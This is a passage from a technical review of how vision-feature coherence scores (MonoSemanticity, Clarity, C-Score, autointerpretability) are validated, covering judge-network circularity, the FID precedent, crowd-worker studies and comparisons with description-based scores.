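Bağcı and colleagues ran a comparison that shows the effect of this circularity. They find which units in the previous layer contribute to a neuron's strongest activations, cluster those patterns of contribution, and divide the neuron's incoming weights between the clusters. They compared this method with clustering DINOv2's activations directly, and with a control that divides each neuron's weights at random.

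They scored the features in three ways. The first, C-Score, is a version of MS that uses the top 100 images and DINOv2's own embedding of the place where the unit fires most. In the second, three vision-language models (which take images and text as input) compared grids of nine activating images and picked the more coherent grid. The third, SIM@1, describes each unit with a single concept and measures how well the presence of that concept, as estimated by SigLIP 2, predicts the unit's activation on new images.

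| Method | C-Score (%) | Rank by vision-language models | SIM@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 3 | 25.7 |
| Clusters of activations, k-means | 78.6 | 5 | 27.3 |
| Clusters of contributions, HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 1 | 34.1 |
| Clusters of contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 2 | 35.6 |
| Random division of each neuron | 35.7 | 4 | 13.4 |

(HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.)

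The two methods with the highest self-judged scores rank third and last when vision-language models judge them. K-means clusters of activations score more than twice as high on C-Score as the random division, but the vision-language models rank them below it. Bağcı and colleagues had expected k-means to get high C-Scores because its features are centroids in the same space that C-Score uses.

Self-judging may not account for the whole gap. C-Score compares embeddings of the patch where a unit fires, but the vision-language models received whole images without the patch marked, so unrelated backgrounds could count against a feature. SIM@1 also uses whole images. Scoring crops of the same patches with an unrelated encoder would separate the effect of self-judging from the effect of using patches instead of whole images.

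A milder version of the pattern appears in eight other settings with different layers, networks and expansion factors. In all eight, the subunits get the highest C-Score of any method tested, but the vision-language models rank them first in only four. On a ConvNeXt network, the vision-language models rank them fourth, behind three kinds of SAE with lower C-Scores.

### Scores without an encoder

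One response is to score latents without a judge, as Filus and Pokuciński do with their Tversky score. It compares images by the SAE latents they activate. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. The similarity of two images is the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If one image activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2 and 5, their similarity is 2/5. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it.

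This avoids the geometry of an outside embedding space, but the SAE now supplies both the features and the similarities. If its latents tend to fire together on the same images, they will score well even if nobody can say what the images have in common. The similarity also has a small built-in floor, like the a² above, because any two images compared share at least the latent being scored. For example, two images that each have ten active latents and share only that one have a similarity of 1/19.

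The Tversky score captures some differences that MS misses. Filus and Pokuciński show a DINOv3 latent whose images mix animals, textures, boats and food, and another whose images mix islands and musical instruments. The Tversky score is 0.05 for the first and 0.12 for the second, which seems the right order. MS is around 0.3 for both, but higher for the first.

Their wider evidence is less independent than it looks, because it relies on embeddings from the network that the SAE was built on. In 16 of 18 SAEs on DINOv3, the Tversky score and MS correlate at more than 0.75 across latents. Latents with a high Tversky score also have activating images whose embeddings vary less. These results show that several measures of coherence inside one network agree, but they don't test whether a measure from outside the network would agree too.

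### Different weights, similar training

Giving the judge different weights removes the strict circularity but may leave much of the bias. Suppose again that a feature's activating images share a component a in the judged network and a component f·a in the judge's embeddings, where f is between 0 and 1. The shared component then adds f²a² to their similarity. If a = 0.6, it adds 0.36 when f = 1 (self-judging) and 0.09 when f = 0.5.

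f depends on how strongly the judge encodes the same property, not on whether people recognise it, so errors can go in both directions. If both networks pick up an odd regularity in web photos and f is 0.9, the feature gains 0.29 even if its images look unrelated to people. If a feature responds to an obvious concept that the judge barely encodes and f is 0.1, it gains only 0.004.

In the studies above, the judge and the judged network sometimes have very similar training. Qin and colleagues trained their sparse models with CLIP's objective on MetaCLIP, a dataset designed to reproduce how OpenAI selected CLIP's data, and used OpenAI's CLIP as the judge. The sparse models and the judge both learned to group images by their captions, so we expect them to agree about many images. The SAEs in that comparison were also trained on CLIP models, which probably makes it less unfair, but they learned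 to reconstruct activations rather than match captions.

DINOv2 learned without captions, so it seems a more independent judge for CLIP, but its developers selected its training images from a large pool of web images for their resemblance to existing datasets, including ImageNet. Pach and colleagues trained and scored their SAEs on ImageNet. DINOv2 may therefore make its finest distinctions among the kinds of things ImageNet contains, such as its more than 100 breeds of dog. A latent for one breed could easily score higher than an equally clean latent for a type of social occasion. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

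In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave another, more general reason to expect networks to agree. They argued that networks converge on similar representations as they become more capable, even when their architectures and training objectives differ. Among the 78 vision models they compared, those that did well on more tasks agreed more closely about which images are neighbours.

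The extent of the convergence is disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in 2026 that the usual measures of agreement rise with network size for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement on which items are close neighbours remained. Coherence scores average the similarities themselves, so that agreement should matter most for tight features, whose images are all close neighbours.

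Xu and colleagues used two judges on their 150 SAEs, which allows a small test of how closely the judges agree. The judged networks are image generators, so they share less with either judge than CLIP shares with SigLIP. For each latent, the researchers took the 64 images that activate it most, cropped them around the point where it fires, and gave the same crops to DINOv3, which was trained only on images, and SigLIP 2, which was trained with captions. The correlation between the two judges, calculated from the rounded averages for each SAE, is 0.94 for one generator (Nitro-1-PixArt) and about 0.7 for the other (SANA-Sprint).

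Agreement between judges is encouraging for anyone comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it can't show that the judges are right, because they would also agree if they had the same biases.

Judges differ from people. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues compared networks with human judgements of similarity, including choices of the odd one out among three objects. A network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, and others poorly, such as royal and sports-related objects. A larger judge with the same kind of training is therefore unlikely to match people much better, and two judges of that kind may fail on the same concepts.

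### The precedent of FID

A similar problem has already arisen in image generation. For years, researchers ranked image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They compute it by running real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photos, and measuring the distance between the two sets of embeddings. A lower FID is supposed to mean more realistic images.

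Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues found in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that the Inception embeddings used to compute FID stay very close to the network's ImageNet classifications, even for images such as portraits that don't belong to any ImageNet class. They lowered FID substantially, without improving the individual images, by choosing generated images so that Inception predicted each class about as often as it did for real images.

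"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" also describes a generator that seems to have gained a better FID by accident, without producing better images. The generator had a component pretrained on ImageNet, and it reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2, although people rated its images as worse. Its developers hadn't trained it on FID, but had used a network that learned from the same data as the judge.

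FID is a close but imperfect analogy for coherence scores, because it compares two whole sets of images, while a coherence score is computed from one set for each feature. In both cases, the judge's training data can give some methods an advantage that is hard to see until someone changes the judge or asks people.

### Concepts that a judge doesn't encode

A judge's training also determines what it fails to encode. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues searched for image pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6. Many of these pairs differed in ways obvious to people, such as the direction an animal faces, the number of objects, their positions or the camera's viewpoint. Captions often omit such details, so training CLIP to match images with captions does little to make it encode them.

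The effect on a coherence score depends on what else the images share. A feature for dogs that face left will get a high score from CLIP because its images all show dogs. The score would be just as high if the feature fired for dogs facing either way, so it doesn't reflect the feature's selectivity for direction. A feature for anything that faces left, whether dogs, cars or teapots, will score close to the baseline for random images, although people could probably work out the concept after looking at the images for a while.

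Image-only judges have other gaps. In DINO-style training, the developers mirror, recolour and blur some of the crops at random, and the student still has to match the teacher. This pushes the network to ignore left and right, exact colours and sharpness, so a feature for one shade of green may well score lower than it deserves. The network still keeps some of this information, since Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 latents for blur and illumination. Texture features could score too low with a caption-trained judge, because few captions mention the weave of a fabric or the grain of wood.

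A judge trained on web photos probably treats all chest X-rays as similar, so its scores for X-ray latents depend heavily on the image pool. In a pool of mixed photos, almost any latent that fires on X-rays would score too high for coherence, including one that mixes fractures with pneumonia. In a pool of only X-rays, a latent for hairline fractures might score too low, such as 0.905 when random pairs average 0.90. Subtracting the baseline can't recover detail that the judge never encoded. A judge trained on medical images would be better, provided that it isn't also the network being judged.

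### Choosing and training features with the judge

Biases like these matter more once someone optimises for the judge's score, because optimising will select features that the judge overrates as well as features that are interpretable.

Circularity takes a mild form when the same network selects features and then scores them. Xu and colleagues let a user ask for a change such as "red dress", and use SigLIP 2 to find the latent whose activating crops best match the text. They add that latent's direction to the generator's activations, then use SigLIP 2 again to measure how much better the edited region matches the request. They report the result at whichever strength scores highest. Retrieving latents by subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" beats direct matching in all 45 comparisons on this measure.

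The edits are real changes to the image, so the result isn't strictly circular. But both the choice of latent and the final score depend on what SigLIP 2 classifies as a red dress. A second encoder or a few human raters could show how much of the advantage is specific to SigLIP 2.

Training on the score applies much stronger pressure. For each batch of 2,048 images, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compute the MS of every active latent, average the scores, and subtract the average from 1. They multiply the result by a coefficient λ and add it to the SAE's usual loss. In their speed test, this only increased the time for an epoch of training from 6.81 to 7.08 seconds.

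*MonoLoss* names no encoder for the similarities other than the networks that supply the SAEs' input. Its references to pre-extracted embeddings suggest that those networks also supplied the similarities, in both training and testing. If so, the strict form of circularity applies, and the SAEs were trained to do well on a test defined by their own input.

The scores rose a lot. For BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP, the average MS on Open Images rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance explained fell by less than one percentage point. On a supervised vision transformer, the average on ImageNet rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but reconstruction quality fell more. Only one combination of SAE and network did slightly worse.

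An average of 0.361 would be surprisingly low if CLIP was the judge, because CLIP's baseline similarity was 0.42 or higher in the other studies. The likely reason is that latents that never fire score zero but still count towards the average. About a quarter of the latents would have to never fire to bring the average down from 0.48 to 0.36. A change in the average can therefore reflect the number of latents that fire as well as their coherence.

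The frozen encoder rules out the crudest way to lower the loss, making all images look alike. Training can still lower it by abandoning difficult latents. With SigLIP 2 as the input network and the largest λ, nearly 40% of the latents dropped to a score of zero. Several latents can also learn the same easy concept, since the loss doesn't require them to differ. Among the examples from one type of SAE, the latents ranked 145th and 392nd both fire for cats, and those ranked 9th and 46th both fire for jellyfish. A redundancy score would show how common this is, which a few selected examples can't do.

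When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers by applying the loss directly to a pretrained network's last layer, the network overfit to a fixed subset of images that kept MS high, a clear case of exploiting the score. They avoided this by adding a linear layer and applying the loss there. In one example from the adjusted set-up, a unit fired on 73 images, compared with 2,837 for a unit of the same rank without the loss, and the 73 images look much more coherent. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the largest λ but fell slightly at the three smaller values.

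*MonoLoss* includes one test that doesn't depend on any judge. It measures class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of SAE and network. For BatchTopK SAEs, it went from 0.144 to 0.462 on CLIP, from 0.233 to 0.326 on SigLIP 2 and from 0.152 to 0.723 on the supervised transformer. This is evidence that the latents became more selective for classes, because the purity of a latent that fired on fewer images at random would stay close to zero.

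But purity has some of the same biases as MS. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a latent that fires on n images can't have a purity above 50/n. In an SAE with 8,192 latents and 64 active per image, the average latent fires on about 390 validation images, and a latent that fires on that many can't have a purity above about 0.13. An average purity of 0.723 is possible only if most latents fire on far fewer images. A latent that fired on every dog and nothing else would still have low purity. The largest gains also came from the network trained to predict labels, which presumably already placed images of the same class close together.

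*MonoLoss* reports no scores from a second judge or from people, so it doesn't show whether the gains would hold under a different judge. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues say that MS is sensitive to the quality of the embeddings and suggest using several encoders in future work. The class purity results make it fairly likely that scores for object categories would also improve under DINOv2, though probably by less. However, the clusters of activations in *DUNE* had excellent self-judged scores that other tests didn't confirm, which is a reason for caution.

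### Independent judges and controls

The first defence is to choose a judge that has as little as possible in common with the judged network, and to keep it out of training and selection. An image-only judge is a reasonable start for a caption-trained network. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are both suitable judges for the diffusion transformers, but SigLIP 2 is no longer independent if it also selects the latents.

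Using several judges helps most when researchers look at where the judges disagree. Across the 12 sets of DINOv2 features that Bağcı and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between CLIP's Clarity scores and the vision-language models' choices is 0.64. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from semi-NMF, a method that factorises the activations into parts, and without it the correlation is 0.95. The vision-language models preferred semi-NMF's features in 78% of comparisons, more than for any other method, while CLIP gave them a Clarity of 0.56, below the 0.60 of the original neurons.

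An average of the two judges would have hidden this. Looking at the semi-NMF features directly would be worthwhile, because they may share something easy to describe that CLIP's embeddings don't reflect. The vision-language models could also be wrong, and they aren't fully independent of CLIP-style judges, since at least one, Gemma 3, processes images with a SigLIP encoder.

Negative controls show how high a score can get without any learned concept. The random division in *DUNE*, for example, scores 35.7% on C-Score, almost the same as the original neurons (36.2%), so having more units doesn't raise the score by itself. A similar control for SAEs would take random directions in the activation space, keep as many images for each as a typical latent has, and score those images with the same judge.

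An untrained network is a more demanding control. Its features respond to simple properties such as colour and brightness, and images that share these often have other things in common. If a random filter happens to respond to blue in the upper half of the image, its top images may all show open sky, and any judge will rate them as similar. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance. In language models, Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs on randomly initialised transformers got interpretability scores similar to those on trained ones. A coherence score for a trained network means much more if the same architecture with random weights scores clearly lower under the same judge.

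A researcher could test the judge with positive controls before using it to score features. Each control would be a set of images that share a known property, such as three objects, a left-facing subject or a particular fabric, but otherwise vary. If the judge rates a set no higher than random images, its low scores are not evidence that features that might respond to that property are uninterpretable. The same sets could be used to compare candidate judges, and each would need only a few dozen images.

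## User studies of coherence scores

Researchers have compared MS and Clarity with the judgments of crowd workers, who looked at sets of activating images and said which were more alike or easier to understand. The scores mostly matched their judgments. But for features with similar MS scores, agreement was close to chance, and the workers were never tested on whether they knew what a feature responds to.

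### The MonoSemanticity study

Pach and colleagues showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activate one feature, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs of features. A pair counted as an agreement if the majority chose the feature with the higher MS.

All the features came from the last layer of CLIP or SigLIP. They were a random selection of raw CLIP neurons, latents from a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP, and latents from a BatchTopK SAE on SigLIP. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 4 and K = 20. When pairing the features, Pach and colleagues balanced the number of pairs with small, medium and large gaps in score.

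The 71 workers gave between 1 and 205 answers each, with a median of 24, and earned $0.02 per answer, or about $60 in total. A worker would have had to compare two grids every nine seconds to make $8 an hour. The preprint doesn't mention any attention checks, but the workers were probably attentive, because the majority agreed with MS on all 63 pairs with the widest gaps. The chance of 63 correct majorities would be about one in six if each worker had been right 90% of the time on those pairs, and about one in a thousand if each had been right 80% of the time.

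In the published version, Pach and colleagues report 82.8% agreement overall. Agreement rises from 56.6% for pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1 to 100% for pairs whose scores differ by 0.8 to 0.9. The preprint's main text gives 79.0% overall and a range of 55.7% to 93.5%. These figures don't match the table in the preprint's appendix, which is much closer to the published results. The table groups pairs by the difference between their DINOv2 scores and also gives the agreement when CLIP is the judge.

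| Gap in DINOv2 scores | Pairs | DINOv2 agrees with people | CLIP agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

### Close pairs and the overall figure

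The 82.8% figure gives equal weight to gaps of every size between 0 and 0.9, but small gaps are more common among real pairs of latents. In the BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, latents have an average score of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the scores followed a bell curve, two randomly chosen latents would differ by less than 0.1 about 32% of the time, and by 0.5 or more only about 4% of the time. Weighting the DINOv2 column by how often each gap would occur gives an agreement of about 68%. The true distribution is probably skewed towards low scores, which would make small gaps even more common.

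A judge that guessed at random would agree with people on about half the pairs. With 126 pairs, the standard error of that agreement rate is about 4.5 percentage points, so the observed 56.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. On all 376 pairs with gaps below 0.3, DINOv2 agrees with people 64% of the time.

Researchers most need a score for those pairs. If one feature fires for close-ups of koalas and another fires for a jumble of objects, a glance at the images is enough to tell which is more coherent. It is much harder to pick the best hundred latents out of several thousand, or to tell whether a change in training made a particular latent cleaner, and both tasks involve many small gaps.

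Low agreement on close pairs doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed. Two features may be equally coherent, in which case there is no right answer. The workers may also have disagreed with one another, and a majority of three is a noisy measure of what people in general would choose. If 60% of people prefer one grid, a majority of three will choose the other about 35% of the time. The preprint doesn't report how often all three workers agreed, and the released data lists only the majority's choice. Some of the close pairs may also consist of two raw neurons. MS gives nearly all raw neurons the same score, so it could hardly do better than chance on these pairs.

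The study also doesn't show whether people's judgments of whole SAEs would match MS, because the workers compared only individual latents. A gap of 0.04 between two SAEs' average scores could be meaningful even though a gap of 0.04 between two latents is not, because errors on individual latents may cancel out over thousands of them. But they won't cancel out if the judge consistently overrates one SAE's latents. We also can't compare the SAEs by counting how often the workers preferred Matryoshka latents to BatchTopK ones, because the pairs were a deliberately balanced sample.

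### DINOv2 and CLIP on the same answers

Adding up the rows of the table gives 81% agreement for both DINOv2 and CLIP. The appendix also groups the pairs by the gap between their CLIP scores, and adding up those rows gives 80% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. CLIP's lead is therefore about 5 to 15 pairs out of 1,000. If the two judges made different choices on 100 pairs and each was equally likely to be right, a lead of 10 pairs either way would not be unusual.

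The judges' agreement rates are identical to the nearest percentage point on the 269 pairs with score gaps of at least 0.6, so these pairs can't be used to tell the judges apart. Most judges would probably do well on them, because one feature in each pair has a high score and the other scores much lower. Testing a deliberately weak judge, such as one that compares only average colours, would have shown how easy these pairs are.

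The informative pairs are those on which DINOv2 and CLIP choose different features. The preprint doesn't give their number, but they are probably most common among the close pairs. If the two judges agreed with people on 56% and 60% of close pairs and their errors were independent, they would choose the same feature only about 51% of the time. Averaging their scores might then match people's choices better than either judge alone.

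The tie slightly eases the concern about circularity. CLIP scored features from CLIP and from SigLIP, which has similar training, and its scores still agreed with people as often as DINOv2's did. But ImageNet mostly shows recognisable objects, which both judges encode well, so the study provides little evidence about features for things that one judge barely encodes, such as the direction an animal faces.

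The same difference in score means more from CLIP than from DINOv2. When two features' CLIP scores differ by 0.2 to 0.3, CLIP agrees with people 93% of the time. When DINOv2 scores differ by that much, agreement is 71%, and it reaches 93% only when they differ by 0.5 to 0.6. This is consistent with the narrower spread of CLIP's scores.

### The images behind each answer

The workers judged different images from those used to compute the score. Their grids showed the top 16 images from ImageNet's training set. The activations released with the study cover all 50,000 images of the validation set, and Pach and colleagues offer them as the basis for a fair comparison with MS.

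This matters most for features whose top images differ from the others that activate them. If a latent's top 16 images all show parrots but it also fires more weakly for many rulers and cakes, workers would call the grid focused, while MS would be low. In the study, this would count as a possible error by MS, even though the low score correctly reflects images the workers never saw. Raw neurons have the opposite problem, because their top images barely affect MS.

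Clarity computed on the 16 images in each grid would better reflect what people saw. The released data lists those images, so one could test whether Clarity matches the workers' judgments more often than MS does. If so, that would be evidence that Clarity better describes a feature's top images, but not necessarily the whole feature.

The number of images in the grid also affects the results. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used GPT-5.4 instead of people to classify neurons as monosemantic or not, and varied the number of top images from 2 to 50. GPT-5.4 classified fewer neurons as monosemantic as the number of images increased, and the rate began to settle at around 20 images, which is fairly close to a grid of 16. The gap between the study's two groups of neurons stayed about the same at every grid size, so small grids may make all features seem more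 interpretable without much affecting comparisons between groups.

### The SemanticLens studies

Dreyer and colleagues ran three studies to test the measures in SemanticLens, each on neurons from the second-to-last layer of ResNet classifiers. They recruited over 218 participants on Mechanical Turk for 15-minute tasks that paid a base of $2 plus a performance bonus. Participants and the judge both received cropped images, so these studies mostly avoid the mismatch in the MS study.

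| Measure tested | Images shown | Participants' task | Results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Groups of 10 | Choose the clearer of two groups, and rate one group | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Groups of 20 | Say how many themes a group has | 85 of 108 |
| Similarity of two neurons | Three groups of 10 | Find the odd one out, and rate confidence and similarity | 59 of 108 |

In the Clarity study, participants chose which of two groups of images was "clearer and easier to understand". They also rated how easily they could understand a single group's common theme, on a five-point scale from very unclear to very clear. As a check, some questions paired a real neuron's images with a group in which every image came from a different neuron. Dreyer and colleagues removed participants who picked the real neuron less than 70% of the time.

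The reported correlations between the measures and people's answers are above 0.74. A correlation of 0.74 means that a measure accounts for about 55% of the variation in the answers. This is good evidence that Clarity tracks people's impressions. The correlations are hard to compare with the 82.8% for MS, which is a rate of agreement on pairs selected to include many wide gaps.

For polysemanticity, participants could answer that a group of images had one theme, two themes, three or more, or no common theme. The clustering-based measure matched these answers better than Clarity did, which supports having a separate measure for features with several meanings. But Dreyer and colleagues probably put Clarity at a disadvantage by coding one theme as 0, two or more as 1, and no common theme as 0.5. This scale places a group of completely unrelated images in the middle, although such a group would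 tend to get the lowest Clarity.

The third study had an objectively right answer, because two of the three groups came from the same neuron and the other came from a different one. Participants identified the odd group 85.6% of the time, while comparing the groups' average embeddings identified it more than 97% of the time. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures can be even more reliable than people, but note that Mechanical Turk workers often hurry.

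The judge's higher accuracy helps in finding differences between neurons, but it may be a drawback in predicting what people can understand, since a judge can pick up distinctions that people miss. Dreyer and colleagues found that the computed similarity was worse than participants' own ratings of similarity and confidence at identifying the sets on which fewer than 65% of participants were right. They suspect that people struggle when the outlier resembles the other two groups, and also when those two groups don't look much alike.

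The filtering in this study may have raised the correlations. Dreyer and colleagues removed participants with low accuracy and those whose confidence didn't tend to fall as the groups became more similar, which left only 55% of the results. They then reported that computed similarity correlates with both confidence and perceived similarity. Removing people whose answers didn't follow the expected pattern makes that result more likely. The polysemanticity study has a milder version of the problem. Its check questions used the neurons with the highest Clarity, so participants who saw several themes in those neurons' images were more likely to be removed.

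Dreyer and colleagues also compared how well four models judge the similarity of neurons: DINOv2, OpenAI's original CLIP, a CLIP trained on the public LAION dataset, and the newer MobileCLIP. The newer and more capable CLIP models matched people's judgments better. This doesn't contradict the near-tie in the MS study, which tested only one CLIP model and used majority votes. Ratings on a scale can reveal smaller differences than votes can, especially when many votes concern easy pairs. The comparison also measured similarity between two neurons' images rather than among one neuron's images, and the best judge of one may not be the best judge of the other.

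### Similarity and understanding

Participants in the MS study say how similar the images look, and MS is an average of image similarities, so high agreement shows that the judge's similarities roughly match people's. It is weaker evidence that people can name the feature or predict what activates it.

For example, one grid might show close-ups of brown fur from bears, dogs and monkeys, and another might show violins, drum kits and harps. Asked which set looks more similar, most people would probably choose the fur, and so would most judges. This would count as a success for the score. Yet the instruments are easy to name, and someone who had seen them could confidently predict that the feature would fire for a trumpet. The phrase "focused on the same thing" might lead some workers to choose the instruments. The question combines two criteria, and we can't tell which one a worker used.

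*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies MS to 50 latents of an SAE in a recommender system and makes the same distinction. It points out that a latent can have a consistent, understandable label and still score low if its items are spread widely across the embedding space.

The Clarity study came closer to asking about understanding. It told participants that each group had a common theme and asked how easy the theme was to understand or label. But participants didn't have to write the label down, so they could rate a theme as very clear even if they had misidentified it.

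People can misjudge how well they understand a network's features. In a study by Colin and colleagues, participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 came last in a separate test of locating features, scoring 71 against 86 for a supervised transformer of similar size. Confidence also correlated only weakly with the two measures of description quality (0.34 and 0.30). Ratings of clarity could easily have the same problem.

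When choosing between two grids, a worker can also answer by elimination, rejecting one that is obviously a jumble without working out what the images in the other have in common. Colin and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the two-choice prediction tests. When they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each feature's activation range, which reveal little about the feature, participants still answered correctly 60% of the time for a ResNet-50.

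The kind of similarity probably also matters. Colin and colleagues compared each model's own similarities with human judgments. Models that matched people on broad distinctions, such as a buffalo being more like a spider than like grass, tended to have features that people could locate (a correlation of 0.84). Matching people on fine visual differences had no significant relationship with how well people understood the features. This evidence is only suggestive because it concerns six networks being judged rather than the judges. Still, asking people which images look more alike may well draw their attention to fine visual resemblance.

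Similarity is still relevant to understanding, since the Machine Interpretability Score predicts people's accuracy on the prediction test well using only a judge's similarities. The studies of MS and Clarity didn't test whether a coherence score also predicts this accuracy well.

### Reusing the answers

Pach and colleagues released their data as a benchmark for new scores. According to the preprint, one file lists the 1,000 pairs with the majority's choice and both judges' scores. Another lists the 16 images in each feature's grid, and a third gives each feature's activation on the 50,000 validation images. Researchers can test a new judge just by embedding the images and recomputing the scores, without recruiting anyone. DreamSim would be an obvious candidate because its developers tuned it on human judgments of similarity.

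The benchmark is less convenient for scores that need more than a feature's own activations. Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky score compares images by all the latents they activate, so computing it would also require the original SAEs. They evaluated it without human answers. Across latents, its correlation with MS ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the network and the SAE. At the lower end, the two scores rank latents very differently, and human answers would help show which ranking is better. Chiaburu and colleagues also computed MS, but their user survey was for a different score, which relies on written descriptions.

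Newer papers also apply MS under conditions that Pach and colleagues didn't test. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses MetaCLIP as the judge and scores latents on both images and text, while the workers in the earlier study saw only images and the study tested only DINOv2 and one CLIP model. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, all 50 scores lie between about 0.075 and 0.201, so the widest gap between any two is about 0.13. For images scored with DINOv2, people agreed with MS on only 56% to 66% of pairs with gaps of that size. The recommender's embeddings have their own scale, so a gap of 0.13 might mean more there, but only a new user study could establish that.

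The released data could also support a better test than the original question. People would see a feature's 16 training images as references, then choose between two new images, one that activates the feature strongly and one that doesn't, selected using the validation activations. This would measure how well people can predict the activations of features that workers have already compared for similarity, so it would show directly how often the feature that looks more coherent is also the one people understand better.

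## Agreement with descriptions, labels and interventions

If a coherence score reflects interpretability, features that score well should also pass tests that don't depend on how alike their images look. For example, a written description of a feature should predict where it fires, and the feature should match labels that people have given to images. Deleting or boosting the feature should also change the network's output in the expected way. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers computed the scores differently.

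### Predicting activations from a description

For language models, a common test is to have one model describe a feature and another predict the feature's activations from the description. The autointerpretability score (AIS) is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images by giving the language model captions to read:

1. Train an SAE on the embeddings of image patches instead of whole images, so that each latent has an activation at each location.
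2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Find the ten images with the highest average activation for a latent. Show a language model the captions and activations for five of them, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask it what the latent responds to.
4. Give a language model that description, along with captions for the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
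5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the actual activations.

A Gemma model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. The tests covered DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer on CUB (bird photos), Caltech 101 (object photos) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With three kinds of SAE, there were 27 combinations. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, and up to 200 of those with the highest average activation were scored. Average AIS ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

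Shuffling the captions for one SAE as a control lowered its average AIS from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions do depend on the captions' descriptions of each square.

A description can have a good AIS and still be wrong. For one latent in an SAE trained on DINOv2, Gemma's description was "green vegetation", and the predictions correlated with the activations at 0.76. But in the examples given to Gemma, a square of blue sky had an activation of 6, the same as a curled leaf and higher than a grassy field. The latent may respond to whatever is behind the bird in a photo. "Green vegetation" would still predict its activations well in a set of bird photos, because much of the background is leaves and grass.

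Chiaburu and colleagues checked AIS against people in a survey of 21 participants, keeping the answers of 16. Participants saw images with the activations printed on them as low, medium or high. They described two latents, which Gemma had labelled as responding to branches and water, and then predicted activations on new images. This took 25 minutes on average for only two latents.

Gemma did better than the participants on both latents, with correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Across 14 images, its accuracy correlated with the participants' at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is some evidence that people and Gemma find the same images difficult. The comparison doesn't show whether AIS ranks features as people would, because that would take many more than two features.

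### Why MS and AIS disagreed

Chiaburu and colleagues compared AIS with MS and five other measures of the same SAEs, covering reconstruction, sparsity and dictionary structure. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had correlations beyond ±0.6, and none of them included MS or AIS. They conclude that no single measure is enough to establish that vision SAEs are interpretable. The correlation between MS and AIS, calculated from the 27 pairs of averages, is −0.33.

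The negative correlation is hard to interpret as evidence against MS because their version of MS divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. The formula in the preprint by Pach and colleagues does the same, but that is almost certainly a misprint. Suppose two latents have equally coherent images, with an average similarity of 0.8, but one fires fully on half of all images and the other on 5%. The published formula, which divides by the total weight, gives both a score of 0.8. Dividing by the number of pairs gives about 0.20 for the first and 0.002 for the second.

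This version of MS therefore favours dense latents, and the SAEs in the study varied greatly in density. The table shows averages over the three networks and three datasets. The matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction.

| SAE | Latents active per patch | Average MS | Average AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
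| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

For every combination of network and dataset, MS ranks the three SAEs from densest to sparsest. AIS always ranks TopK last and usually ranks matching pursuit first. The vanilla SAE is hardly sparse, with about 6,000 latents active on each patch, so its first place on MS is probably due more to the formula than to the interpretability of its latents.

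Each network also had a different judge, which adds to the problem. Average MS was 0.051 for the vision transformer (judged by SigLIP), 0.012 for DINOv2 (judged by the vision transformer) and 0.005 for SigLIP (judged by DINOv2). The tenfold gap between the highest and lowest averages could easily come from differences in the judges' baselines, and it would weaken any correlation with AIS across the 27 combinations.

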